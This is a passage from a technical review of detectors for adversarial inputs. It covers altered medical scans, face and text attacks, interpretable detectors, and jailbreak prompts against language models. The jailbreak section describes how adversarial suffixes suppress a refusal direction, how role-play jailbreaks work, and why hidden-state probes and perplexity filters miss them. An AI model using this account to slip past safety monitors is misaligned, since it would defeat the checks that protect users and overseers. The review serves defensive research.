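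After the instruction, the five readers caught 49% of altered images on average, up from 46%, but they also wrongly rejected 22% of real images, up from 17%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the instruction showed promise because two readers caught significantly more altered images afterwards, but the increase in false alarms weakens that conclusion. Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years of experience caught 14 percentage points more of the altered images but also rejected 16 points more of the real ones, so she had probably become more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart. The least experienced reader ended up rejecting real images more often than altered ones.

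Differences in experience and reading time don't explain which readers did well. The best reader had seven years of experience and spent 51 minutes on the first mixed session, about seven seconds per image. The least experienced reader spent 136 minutes. Two of the readers also judged smaller versions of the images. Before instruction, one of them caught 29% of the altered images at the larger size and 61% at the smaller size, while the other's rate fell from 51% to 31%.

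Radiologists in a clinic might do better because they can consult a patient's earlier scans and medical notes, or worse because nobody has asked them to look for fakes.

### Detectors for three kinds of medical image

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used the kind of faint perturbation familiar from earlier sections. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of three tasks:

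- finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina;
- telling chest X-rays with a collapsed lung from those with no finding;
- telling malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs.

The researchers attacked each network with the one-step gradient attack, BIM, PGD and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. With each pixel value changed by at most 1/255, the three multi-step attacks cut accuracy from 88–94% to below 1%.

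Ma and colleagues tested four detectors. The first measures how densely the activations of clean images surround those of a new image, and the second is LID, the nearest-neighbour method described earlier. The third feeds the activations of a 128-unit layer near the output into a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The fourth uses a coarsened version of the same activations. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest AUROC across the four attacks, when trained and tested on the same attack.

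| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of clean activations | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| LID | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |
| Activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Coarsened activations | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |

The density and plain-activation detectors were nearly perfect in every test. The other two did worse, especially on the one-step attack. The skin test set was small, with at most 107 clean images.

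In another test, a detector trained on only the one-step attack or only PGD reached an AUROC of 1.00 on each of the other three attacks. Ma and colleagues trained and tested this detector on attacked versions of the same images, so all the clean test images were probably in its training data too. This makes the result weaker evidence that the attacks leave a common trace than it appears.

### Why attacks on scans may stand out

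Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to the way networks represent medical images. An everyday photograph activates a large part of the network's later layers, so a slight distortion doesn't look unusual. A scan typically produces a simple pattern in a small area, which makes a similar distortion easier to detect.

They also used heatmaps to see which parts of an image most influenced the label. An attack on a photograph of a cat moved the most influential area from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In the medical images, attacks moved it from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

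This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on example pictures. The claim that everyday photographs are harder also relies on other papers, where similar detectors often had an AUROC below 0.80 against some attacks. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, however, LID reached 0.997 on one-step attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.65 to 0.94 for the same type of attack on the medical images. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were much larger, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

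The medical networks' sensitivity may be part of the reason. If a change of 1/255 is more than enough to reverse a diagnosis, an attack that makes the largest allowed change may push the activations far beyond those of any normal scan. A more careful attacker could stop earlier or aim for normal-looking activations. Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks on the diseased region might produce activations that a detector can't distinguish from normal ones. *Medical Aegis* (2021) reports that an attack imitating the activations of clean scans completely bypassed the existing detectors tested.

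The same doubt applies to the noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska. They stopped each many-step attack as soon as the label changed, which leaves the image near the decision boundary, where a little noise has the most effect. Their average detection rate of 94.8% leaves out attacks that failed. When they included failed attacks for one chest X-ray network, the rate was 86.1%. They argue that an attacker would find it hard to make a perturbation that survives noise, but they didn't test this. Such an attack weakened the similar test of Roth and colleagues.

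### Newer studies with radiologists

No reader study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether radiologists can pick out scans altered to mislead a diagnostic model. The closest study is *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), in which clinicians assessed X-rays that a diffusion model had altered. The attack lowered a classifier's AUROC for diagnosis to 0.44, worse than guessing, but the clinicians saw a change of diagnosis in only 4.1% of cases. They were judging the diagnosis, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed the tampering.

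Other recent studies used images that AI had generated from scratch or from a real scan, with no attempt to fool a diagnostic model. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes one with 17 radiologists. Before they knew that the set contained fakes, only 41% of them noticed AI-generated images. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average. On X-rays made with ChatGPT, individual radiologists scored between 58% and 92%, and four general-purpose AI models that can read images scored between 57% and 85%, so neither group had a clear lead. A detector built for the task might do better than these models.

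In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that four radiologists caught 45.0% of the generated X-rays and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. They caught 56.1% of the images generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those in which the AI model used text to add a disease to a real, healthy X-ray. The second method is closer to what Zhou and colleagues did with mammograms. When the radiologists later saw the images they had missed next to real X-rays of the same disease, a comparison rarely available in a clinic, they picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

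A larger study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, found higher detection rates. Its 182 radiologists recognised 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones, but they saw only 30 images. Detection rates depend on the method used to make the fakes, which is another reason not to compare figures from different studies.

### What a fair comparison would need

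To compare radiologists with detectors, both would have to judge the same images. Radiologists might do no better than chance on the faint perturbations of Ma and colleagues. A hidden-layer detector's performance on the altered mammograms is harder to predict, because convincing cancerous tissue could produce the same activations as a real tumour. One hint comes from the GAN's own discriminator, which early in training scored real images more than 0.2 above altered ones on average. Zhou and colleagues stopped training when the gap had fallen below 0.01. A new detector trained on the finished images might still find traces that the discriminator missed.

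*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* compares how blurring affects people and machines. Ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, with each exam blurred to a different degree for each reader. The same design would work for a study of altered scans.

The false positive rates would also have to match. The best mammogram reader wrongly rejected about 6% of real images, so her 71% should be compared with the share of altered images that a detector catches when it also flags 6% of real ones. Ma and colleagues give only the AUROC, from which that share can't be determined. Researchers could also have readers rate their suspicion on a scale, then draw a full ROC curve for each person. Altered scans are presumably rare in hospitals, so the comparison would matter most at false positive rates far below 6%.

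Finally, the radiologists should see the diagnostic model's output. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch many faint perturbations this way, because the model's diagnosis wouldn't match what they see in the scan. Neither study tested this. Showing the output would probably help less with the altered mammograms, where the picture may support the wrong diagnosis.

Treating disagreement with the model as a sign of attack would also cause false alarms, because models make ordinary mistakes. The mammogram model misclassified 75 of its 438 real test images. A radiologist who diagnosed every image correctly and flagged every disagreement would therefore flag 17% of the real images, so the detector should be allowed the same false-alarm rate in the comparison.

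## Detectors that offer a reason for their verdict

When a distance-based detector flags an image, a reviewer learns that the image's activations are unusual, but not why. Some researchers have built detectors that use features people can name, such as parts of a face, words in a review or the amount of fine detail in a picture. Many of these detectors score well in their makers' tests, but the reasons they give often don't explain why the model went wrong.

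### Units for eyes, noses and mouths

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, assumed that a face-recognition network normally identifies people by features such as eyes and noses, and that an adversarial face gets its label from activations that nobody can interpret. Their detector, AmI, works with a network called VGG-Face:

1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and note which units change by more than the median for their layer.
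2. Paste the original nose into other people's photographs, and note which units change by no more than the median.
3. Keep only the units that pass both tests. Do the same for each eye and the mouth.
4. Make a second version of the network that strengthens these units and weakens other units with large activations.
5. Flag a photograph if the two versions name different people.

Few units pass both tests. No layer has more than 19 for any one feature, although some layers have thousands of units. On one set of faces, a small classifier given only these units' activations was at least 93.5% accurate at detecting whether a given feature was present.

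Tao and colleagues report that AmI detected an average of 94% of adversarial faces across seven kinds of attack, with a false positive rate of 9.91%. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that the detector was not robust, even against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

The original experiments already gave some reason to doubt the explanation. In one test with adversarial patches, strengthening the named units alone caught 8% of attacks, while weakening the others alone caught 94%. The weakening step also trimmed the edges of some layers' activation grids and stretched the rest back to full size, much like cropping a picture. AmI may therefore have caught these patches partly because their labels changed easily, whether or not the labels depended on eyes and noses. However, strengthening alone caught at least 97% of attacks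 for one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, ran AmI again with its published settings. It caught 19% of attacks in the same patch test, where the original paper had reported 97%. They could match the published rates only by changing a setting called β, which controls how much AmI strengthens a named unit:

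v′ = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))v

Here v is the unit's activation, and min and σ are the lowest activation and the standard deviation for the named units. For a unit three standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies the activation by 1.20 with the published β of 60, and by 1.60 with a β of 5. The best β ranged from 8 to 19 depending on the attack, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which attack to expect.

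With β at 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 Carlini-Wagner images that had fooled VGG-Face. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 attacked images that VGG-Face still labelled correctly. In a much smaller comparison, with at most six faces per set-up, Ma and Ye found that AmI's verdicts also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network.

A reviewer using AmI sees two names that disagree, and the implied reason for the verdict is that the first name didn't come from the face. At the more sensitive setting, the reviewer would see that reason for almost every attacked photograph, including thousands that the network had identified correctly.

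### Attribution in images

Attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. One simple method, leave-one-out, masks a single pixel and measures how far the confidence falls. If confidence in "dog" drops from 0.86 to 0.80 when one pixel is set to zero, that pixel scores 0.06. A negative score means masking the pixel raised the confidence. Scoring every pixel this way produces a heatmap.

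Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, noticed that the scores are more spread out for adversarial images than for clean ones. They suspect that attacks push images into an unstable region, where small changes have large effects. Their simplest detector flags an image if the interquartile range of its scores, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is too wide.

This works for adversarial images near the decision boundary but does poorly when the network's confidence varies from one adversarial image to another. The full method, ML-LOO, therefore also calculates how much each pixel contributes to units in the hidden layers. It measures the spread of these contributions for each unit and combines the results with logistic regression. The table compares ML-LOO and the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 after training on Carlini-Wagner images of mixed confidence.

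| Confidence of the adversarial images | AUROC of ML-LOO | AUROC of Mahalanobis | Caught by ML-LOO at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.711 | 0.641 | 21% |
| Mixed | 0.840 | 0.640 | 42% |
| High | 0.988 | 0.966 | 94% |

In a separate test, after training only on ordinary Carlini-Wagner images, ML-LOO reached an AUROC of 0.992 on DeepFool but 0.796 on the one-step gradient attack, where it detected 14% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate.

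Yang, Chen and colleagues remark that people can see the difference between the heatmaps of a clean image and its adversarial copy. But they compared the two side by side, and a reviewer has only one heatmap. These heatmaps also come from the simpler detector. The better detector relies on the spread of scores across many unnamed hidden units.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, apply attribution to the last hidden layer instead of the pixels. They use SHAP, which adapts a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players, to score how much each unit in that layer contributes to each class. The scores for each image form a grid with a row for each unit and a column for each class, coloured red where the unit supports the class and blue where it counts against it. A second network uses the grid to classify the image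 as clean or adversarial, with an AUROC of about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

In one example, an attack made a network label a car "cat". The grids for ordinary cars had five distinctive rows, and those for ordinary cats had a patch of red. The altered car's grid kept two of the five rows and gained part of the red patch. This looks like the conflict between visible and non-robust features described earlier, though Fidel and colleagues call this reading speculation. A reviewer could perhaps learn to spot such mixtures, but the rows stand for numbered units, so the grid wouldn't show what in the photograph had caused the mixture.

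### Removing words from a review

Words are easier to interpret than pixels or hidden units. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector for attacks that replace a few words in a text. It removes one word at a time, putting a marker for an unknown word in its place, and measures how far the originally predicted class still leads:

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ) for the predicted class − the highest f(x without xᵢ) for any other class

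Here f gives the logits, and WDR stands for word-level differential reaction. A negative score means that removing the word changes the label. In one example, a review called a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the classifier changed its label from negative to positive.

| Word removed | Original review: lead of "negative" | Altered review: lead of "positive" |
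|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" or its replacement "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" or its replacement "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either replacement word restores the original label. The other words also matter more than they did in the original review. Removing "absolutely" hardly affects the original review but eliminates most of the predicted label's lead in the altered one. Single pixels similarly have larger effects in adversarial images.

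The detector sorts the scores by size and passes the list to a set of small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 film reviews, half of them attacked. On new reviews it caught 94.2% of attacks. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 92.1 out of 100. One version caught 95.2% of attacks but also flagged 10.5% of clean reviews. If 1 review in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1% of the reviews that version flagged would be adversarial.

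F1 fell to between 68.5 and 75.8 on a collection of short reviews, depending on the attack and the detector's training data. In a short text, one or two ordinary words may decide the label, as replacement words do in an attack. The detector must also run the classifier once for every word. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

A list of words with their scores probably comes closest to showing a cause of all the displays in this section. It identifies the words that changed the label, and a reviewer can see that "the tough trash" is odd English. But the scores alone can't show that anyone put those words there on purpose.

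The detector receives only the sorted scores, so it has no information about which words they belong to. Mosca and colleagues applied SHAP to it and found that the three largest scores mattered most, which fits their idea that an attack depends on two or three words. They say they can't be certain what patterns the detector has learned.

### FeatureLens: 51 measurements of the picture

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their detector interpretable because it uses 51 measurements of the image and a small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters. Nine measurements describe how the image's variation divides between broad shading and fine detail. Another 39 describe brightness gradients, including how many point in each of 36 directions. Two cover edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image is from a set of normal ones.

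When FeatureLens was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Its lowest accuracy on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on was 86.2%. The version that uses decision trees averaged between 92.4% and 98.1% on unfamiliar attacks, depending on the attack used for training. Larger changes were easier to detect in images altered to make vision-language models respond to harmful requests, with accuracy rising from 86.8% when changes were limited to 16/255 to 98.2% when there was no limit.

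The reviewer can see a chart of the measurements that most affect the detector's verdicts. Those at the top have names such as "MidFreqRatio", "FreqEntropy" and "GradHist_20". GradHist_20 is the share of gradients that point in one range of directions. SHAP can also show how much each measurement contributed to the verdict on a single image.

These displays explain the detector in terms of the input, but they can't explain the attacked model because FeatureLens never runs it. Two images with the same 51 measurements get the same verdict and the same explanation, even if only one of them fooled the model.

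The importance chart may not fully explain the detector either. Removing the 14 measurements that seemed to contribute least lowered performance by about 5%, so they must have mattered more together than their individual ratings suggested.

The FeatureLens paper also offers a proof that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. But the proof only separates one clean image from its own adversarial copy, which is possible for any two different points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and only the experiments show how close FeatureLens comes to that.

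### NeuroTrace: a record of the computation

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses only what happens inside the classifier. For each input, it records a graph of the classifier's computation. The nodes are units, or whole channels in convolutional layers, whose activations exceed a threshold. Each node is labelled with summary statistics such as its mean activation, and the connections are labelled with the classifier's weights. A second network uses the graph to estimate the probability that the input is adversarial.

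For each of six attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, a detector trained on 1,600 graphs and tested on 400 was between 96.75% and 99% accurate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught between 89% and 99% of attacks. Accuracy was still at least 96.67% when the detector was trained on attacks that use the network's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, or the reverse. The published percentages for this experiment are consistent with test sets of only 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, in which case a single image would change accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

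The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of the full range, or about 77/255, compared with 8/255 in many of the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. A person could probably see changes that large without any detector. Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at NeuroTrace.

They argue that attacks disrupt the flow of information between layers, which a detector that examines each layer separately would miss. But they haven't yet tested which parts of the graph the detector needs. It might do as well with the activations alone, since detectors that use only activations have also scored highly against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

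The reviewer gets a probability and a stored graph, which Ben Hmida and colleagues suggest investigators could archive and compare with others. The graph describes the model's computation, not the picture or the detector's reasoning. For one small CIFAR-10 photograph, it has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 connections, with no marks to show which of them led to the alarm. Speed may also limit its use, but the paper gives conflicting times for extracting a graph, 15 to 25 milliseconds in one place and 16 to 21 seconds in another.

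### Why a readable display may miss the cause

A full explanation of an adversarial error would show how a change in the input causes a change inside the model, and how that change leads to the wrong label. FeatureLens covers only the input, and NeuroTrace covers only the model. The word scores connect the input to the label, but they don't show why the classifier reacted so strongly to "tough".

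Heatmaps have a similar gap, because they show which parts of an image influenced the model but not what in those parts influenced it. If the area around a cat's face is bright, the model may have responded to the face or to a faint pattern on top of it. The attack described earlier moved the most influential area from a cat's ear to its face, which would have given a reviewer no reason to suspect an attack. If superposition explains why perturbations look like noise, even a perfect attribution might list hundreds of faint, unrelated changes.

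Heatmaps can also change while the label stays the same. Yang, Chen and colleagues cite research in which small perturbations altered gradient-based heatmaps, and attacks designed to alter them. An attacker might therefore be able to pair a wrong label with a convincing heatmap.

Only tests with people could show whether such displays help. Tao and colleagues, Mosca and colleagues, and Ben Hmida and colleagues report none, and neither do the main texts of the ML-LOO and FeatureLens papers. A useful experiment would give one group of reviewers the inputs alone, a second group the inputs with the correct displays, and a third group the inputs with displays from different inputs. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit would not come from the content of the displays. The experiment would also have to count false alarms, since a display might just make people more suspicious,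 as instruction apparently did for one of the radiologists who looked for altered mammograms.

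## Jailbreak prompts and the hidden states of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make such a model do what it would otherwise refuse.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token. A hidden state can include information from all earlier tokens, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The model uses that hidden state to begin its reply. Classifiers that use hidden states often separate jailbreaks or harmful requests from ordinary prompts very well in their developers' tests. But several experiments suggest that these classifiers rely heavily on phrasing and can fail on prompts from another source.

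### Harmful requests and disguised requests

Whether a request is harmful is separate from whether someone wrote the prompt to get around a refusal. People can ask for something harmful in plain words, and a safety-trained model will usually refuse. They can also put a harmless question about baking bread inside a jailbreak's elaborate framing.

Many studies compare disguised harmful requests with plain harmless ones, but leave out plain harmful requests and disguised harmless ones. A detector can score perfectly on such data by recognising the harm, the disguise, or even just the length of the prompt. Other studies use plain harmful requests and call them jailbreaks, so readers can learn little about disguise from their results.

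Some jailbreaks add a suffix of apparent nonsense to a request. A reader notices at once that the suffix is odd but can't tell what it does. Other jailbreaks are fluent, such as those that ask the model to play a role. A reader can understand every sentence in these, and may well guess the author's purpose, but can't see how the words change the model's hidden states.

### Why perplexity catches nonsense and misses fluent text

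Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

Here p is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Suppose a request has 40 tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, followed by a nonsense suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is 100, so a filter with a threshold of 50 would flag it. If the request had 380 such tokens instead of 40, the perplexity would be only about 14, and the filter would miss the suffix. A filter can avoid this problem by scoring short stretches of text separately, since the suffix on its own has a perplexity of 10,000.

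A perplexity filter misses fluent jailbreaks because each word follows plausibly from the last. It can also flag harmless text that is hard for the model to predict, such as serial numbers or unusual computer code. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of uncertainty inside language models, notes that perplexity filters can have a high false positive rate.

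### The refusal direction

Since perplexity measures only how predictable the text is, it can't show how a prompt affects the model's decision to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for that decision in the hidden states of 13 open chat models. They averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

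r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They calculated r for every layer and for several positions after the instruction, and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. When they removed this direction from the hidden states, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused even harmless ones, including a request about the physical benefits of yoga. So the direction affects what the model does, which a correlation alone wouldn't have shown.

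They then tested one nonsense adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and r each time. The similarity was high for the harmful instructions alone and fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. It stayed high with random suffixes, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

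The suffix also affected the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the instruction, but drew mainly on the suffix when it was present.

Suppose a hidden state has two units and averages (3, 2) for harmful instructions and (0, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction r is the difference, (3, 0). A typical harmful instruction has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with r, and a typical harmless one has 0. If a suffix moves the harmful instruction to (0.3, 4), the similarity drops to 0.07. A detector that used only r would classify this prompt as harmless, though another detector might flag the unusual value of its second unit.

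Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also note that earlier work found a representation of harmfulness that suffixes hardly changed. Both findings could be right if models represent harm and refusal separately. A successful jailbreak might then leave the model's information about the harm intact. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) ties the direction more closely to behaviour by computing it from prompts that a model refused and prompts that it didn't.

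Some evidence suggests that fluent rewording also affects refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies harmful instructions paraphrased to look harmless. The features linked to refusal changed little when the models still refused, but more when the paraphrase worked.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property of the input from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

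p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. For a hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, so p is 0.75.

Training fits w and b to labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Depending on the labels, the 0.75 could therefore be the probe's estimated probability that the request is harmful, that the prompt is a jailbreak, or that the jailbreak will succeed.

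Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, tested whether jailbreak prompts could be detected from a language model's internal activity. They collected hidden states and attention outputs from each layer of eight models, reduced each prompt's data at each layer to 20 numbers, and trained a small classifier on those numbers. Jailbreak and benign prompts became reliably separable at early layers. The activations' average size was broadly similar for both, and the differences were in particular layers and token positions.

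Three of the eight were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse. Jailbreaks stood out in these models too, so the signal can't depend entirely on refusal training. This and the early separation suggest that the classifiers may have used wording or style. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, with no optimised suffixes. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the prompts separate well doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

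They also tried skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal, in a version of Llama with its safety training disabled. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. However, they counted incoherent output as a successful defence, and the test jailbreaks came from the same collection as those used in training.

### Probes that predict whether a jailbreak will work

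In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts spanning 35 methods. Their probes predicted whether an attempt would succeed. Because each harmful request is paired with many methods, a probe can't do well just by recognising the request.

When the training and test data contained the same jailbreak methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for two others. Half the examples were successful attempts, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time during training. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better on a Mistral model without safety training.

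The probes had still found something that affected behaviour. When Kirch and colleagues shifted the hidden states away from the pattern that a probe associated with jailbreak success, the models complied with fewer harmful requests. Probes that could learn curved boundaries worked better for this than linear ones. The poor transfer therefore suggests that different jailbreak methods work through different internal patterns, although Kirch and colleagues accept that their probes may have missed a common pattern.

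### What the controls in *False Sense of Security* show

One might expect a probe for harmful requests to transfer better, since whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the method of attack. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* with models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections as the training data. They then trained probes on one harmful and one harmless collection and tested them on others. The table includes these results and those of three further tests.

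| Test prompts | Correct answer | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Two unseen harmful collections | Harmful | 0–43% |
| An unseen harmless collection | Harmless | 5–21% |
| Harmless rewrites of harmful requests, with the same phrasing | Harmless | 63–92% |
| The same rewrites, paraphrased | Harmless | 0–17% |
| Harmless questions with alarming words | Harmless | 40–80% |

The first row includes a probe that classified every request in an unseen harmful collection as harmless, which is a different failure from guessing at random. Another probe, on the largest Gemma model tested, flagged 21.7% of one unseen harmful collection and 20.8% of the unseen harmless one, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a request was harmful.

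Wang and colleagues also trained a much simpler classifier that counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The collections evidently differ so much in vocabulary that a classifier can score well without understanding harm. This result alone doesn't prove that the probes also relied on vocabulary.

The harmless rewrites test more directly whether the probes detect harm or phrasing. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in each harmful request but kept the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that detected harm should have classified most of these rewrites as harmless. The probes flagged at least 63% of them as harmful, which is strong evidence that they were responding to phrasing. They may also have been responding partly to odd language, because GPT-4o was instructed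 to choose similar-sounding substitutes.

Paraphrasing the harmless rewrites removed most of the false alarms, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that phrasing had caused them. But their probes also classified most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, so any new phrasing might have lowered the scores. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would test this. If their scores also fell, the probes would be failing to detect harm when the wording changed.

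The last row uses questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The high false positive rate shows that single words can cause the probes to make errors too.

Other controls make it unlikely that the failure came from one poor design choice. Wang and colleagues read hidden states from the first, middle and last layers of three models. The probes caught between 23% and 46% of harmful requests in one unseen collection, and changing the layer did not solve the problem. Two other kinds of classifier also flagged most of the harmless rewrites. Base models and instruction-tuned models gave similar results.

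When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether a request was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly in each of two harmful and two harmless collections. The models therefore contained information about harmfulness that the probes failed to use. But a better probe might not find the answer in the same hidden states, because a direct question may prompt a model to compute something that it doesn't compute when it only reads the request.

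### A trend in uncertainty that follows the topic

Nikolenko and colleagues avoided training a probe, but ran into a similar problem. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the hidden states of an earlier layer and so gives a provisional set of probabilities for the next token. From these they calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

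Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The researchers measured how steadily entropy rose or fell through the prompt. If the entropies at five positions are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down, so the downward trend scores 0.75.

About two-thirds of the way through the layers, this score distinguished harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen, and 0.759 for Gemma. A downward trend indicated harm in Llama and Qwen, while an upward trend did in Gemma. When the harmless prompts dealt with sensitive topics, such as one asking how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, the AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma, so the score usually rated harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones.

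Nikolenko and colleagues call all the harmful prompts jailbreaks, but the three collections they used consist mainly of direct harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also used all three. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the models complied. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether its meaning is harmful.

Simple features of the text may explain much of the result. In Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with perplexity, prompt length and topic to future work.

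### Evidence that a probe misses at the last token

Many probes read only the last token's hidden state. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied what this misses, using probes modelled on those in SafeSwitch, a safety system for language models. In SafeSwitch, a probe checks the prompt before the model replies, and if it flags the prompt, a second component steers the model towards refusal. This adds little computation because the model has to compute the hidden state anyway, but the second component never acts on a jailbreak that the probe misses.

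Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates. This is a fairer test of disguise than most because the plain and disguised prompts contained the same requests. The harmless test prompts came from the collection of questions with alarming words that Wang and colleagues used. The last two columns show results for a second method, which uses the hidden states of the whole user message.

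| Model | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught, last token | Harmless prompts flagged, last token | Jailbreaks caught, whole message | Harmless prompts flagged, whole message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

Giving the last-token probes more capacity didn't reliably help. The most detailed version caught 78.0% of jailbreaks for Llama but only 55.7% for OLMo3.

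Doda then ran the same probes on every token. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original harmful request inside the template. In all 279, the probe's score was high at some point in that request but had dropped by the last token. For Llama, the score averaged 0.998 at the request and 0.174 at the last token.

Harmless prompts also produced high probe scores partway through. In Llama, their highest score also averaged 0.998. A detector that flagged any prompt with a high-scoring token caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. A single high score in the middle of a jailbreak prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected the harm and then stopped detecting it.

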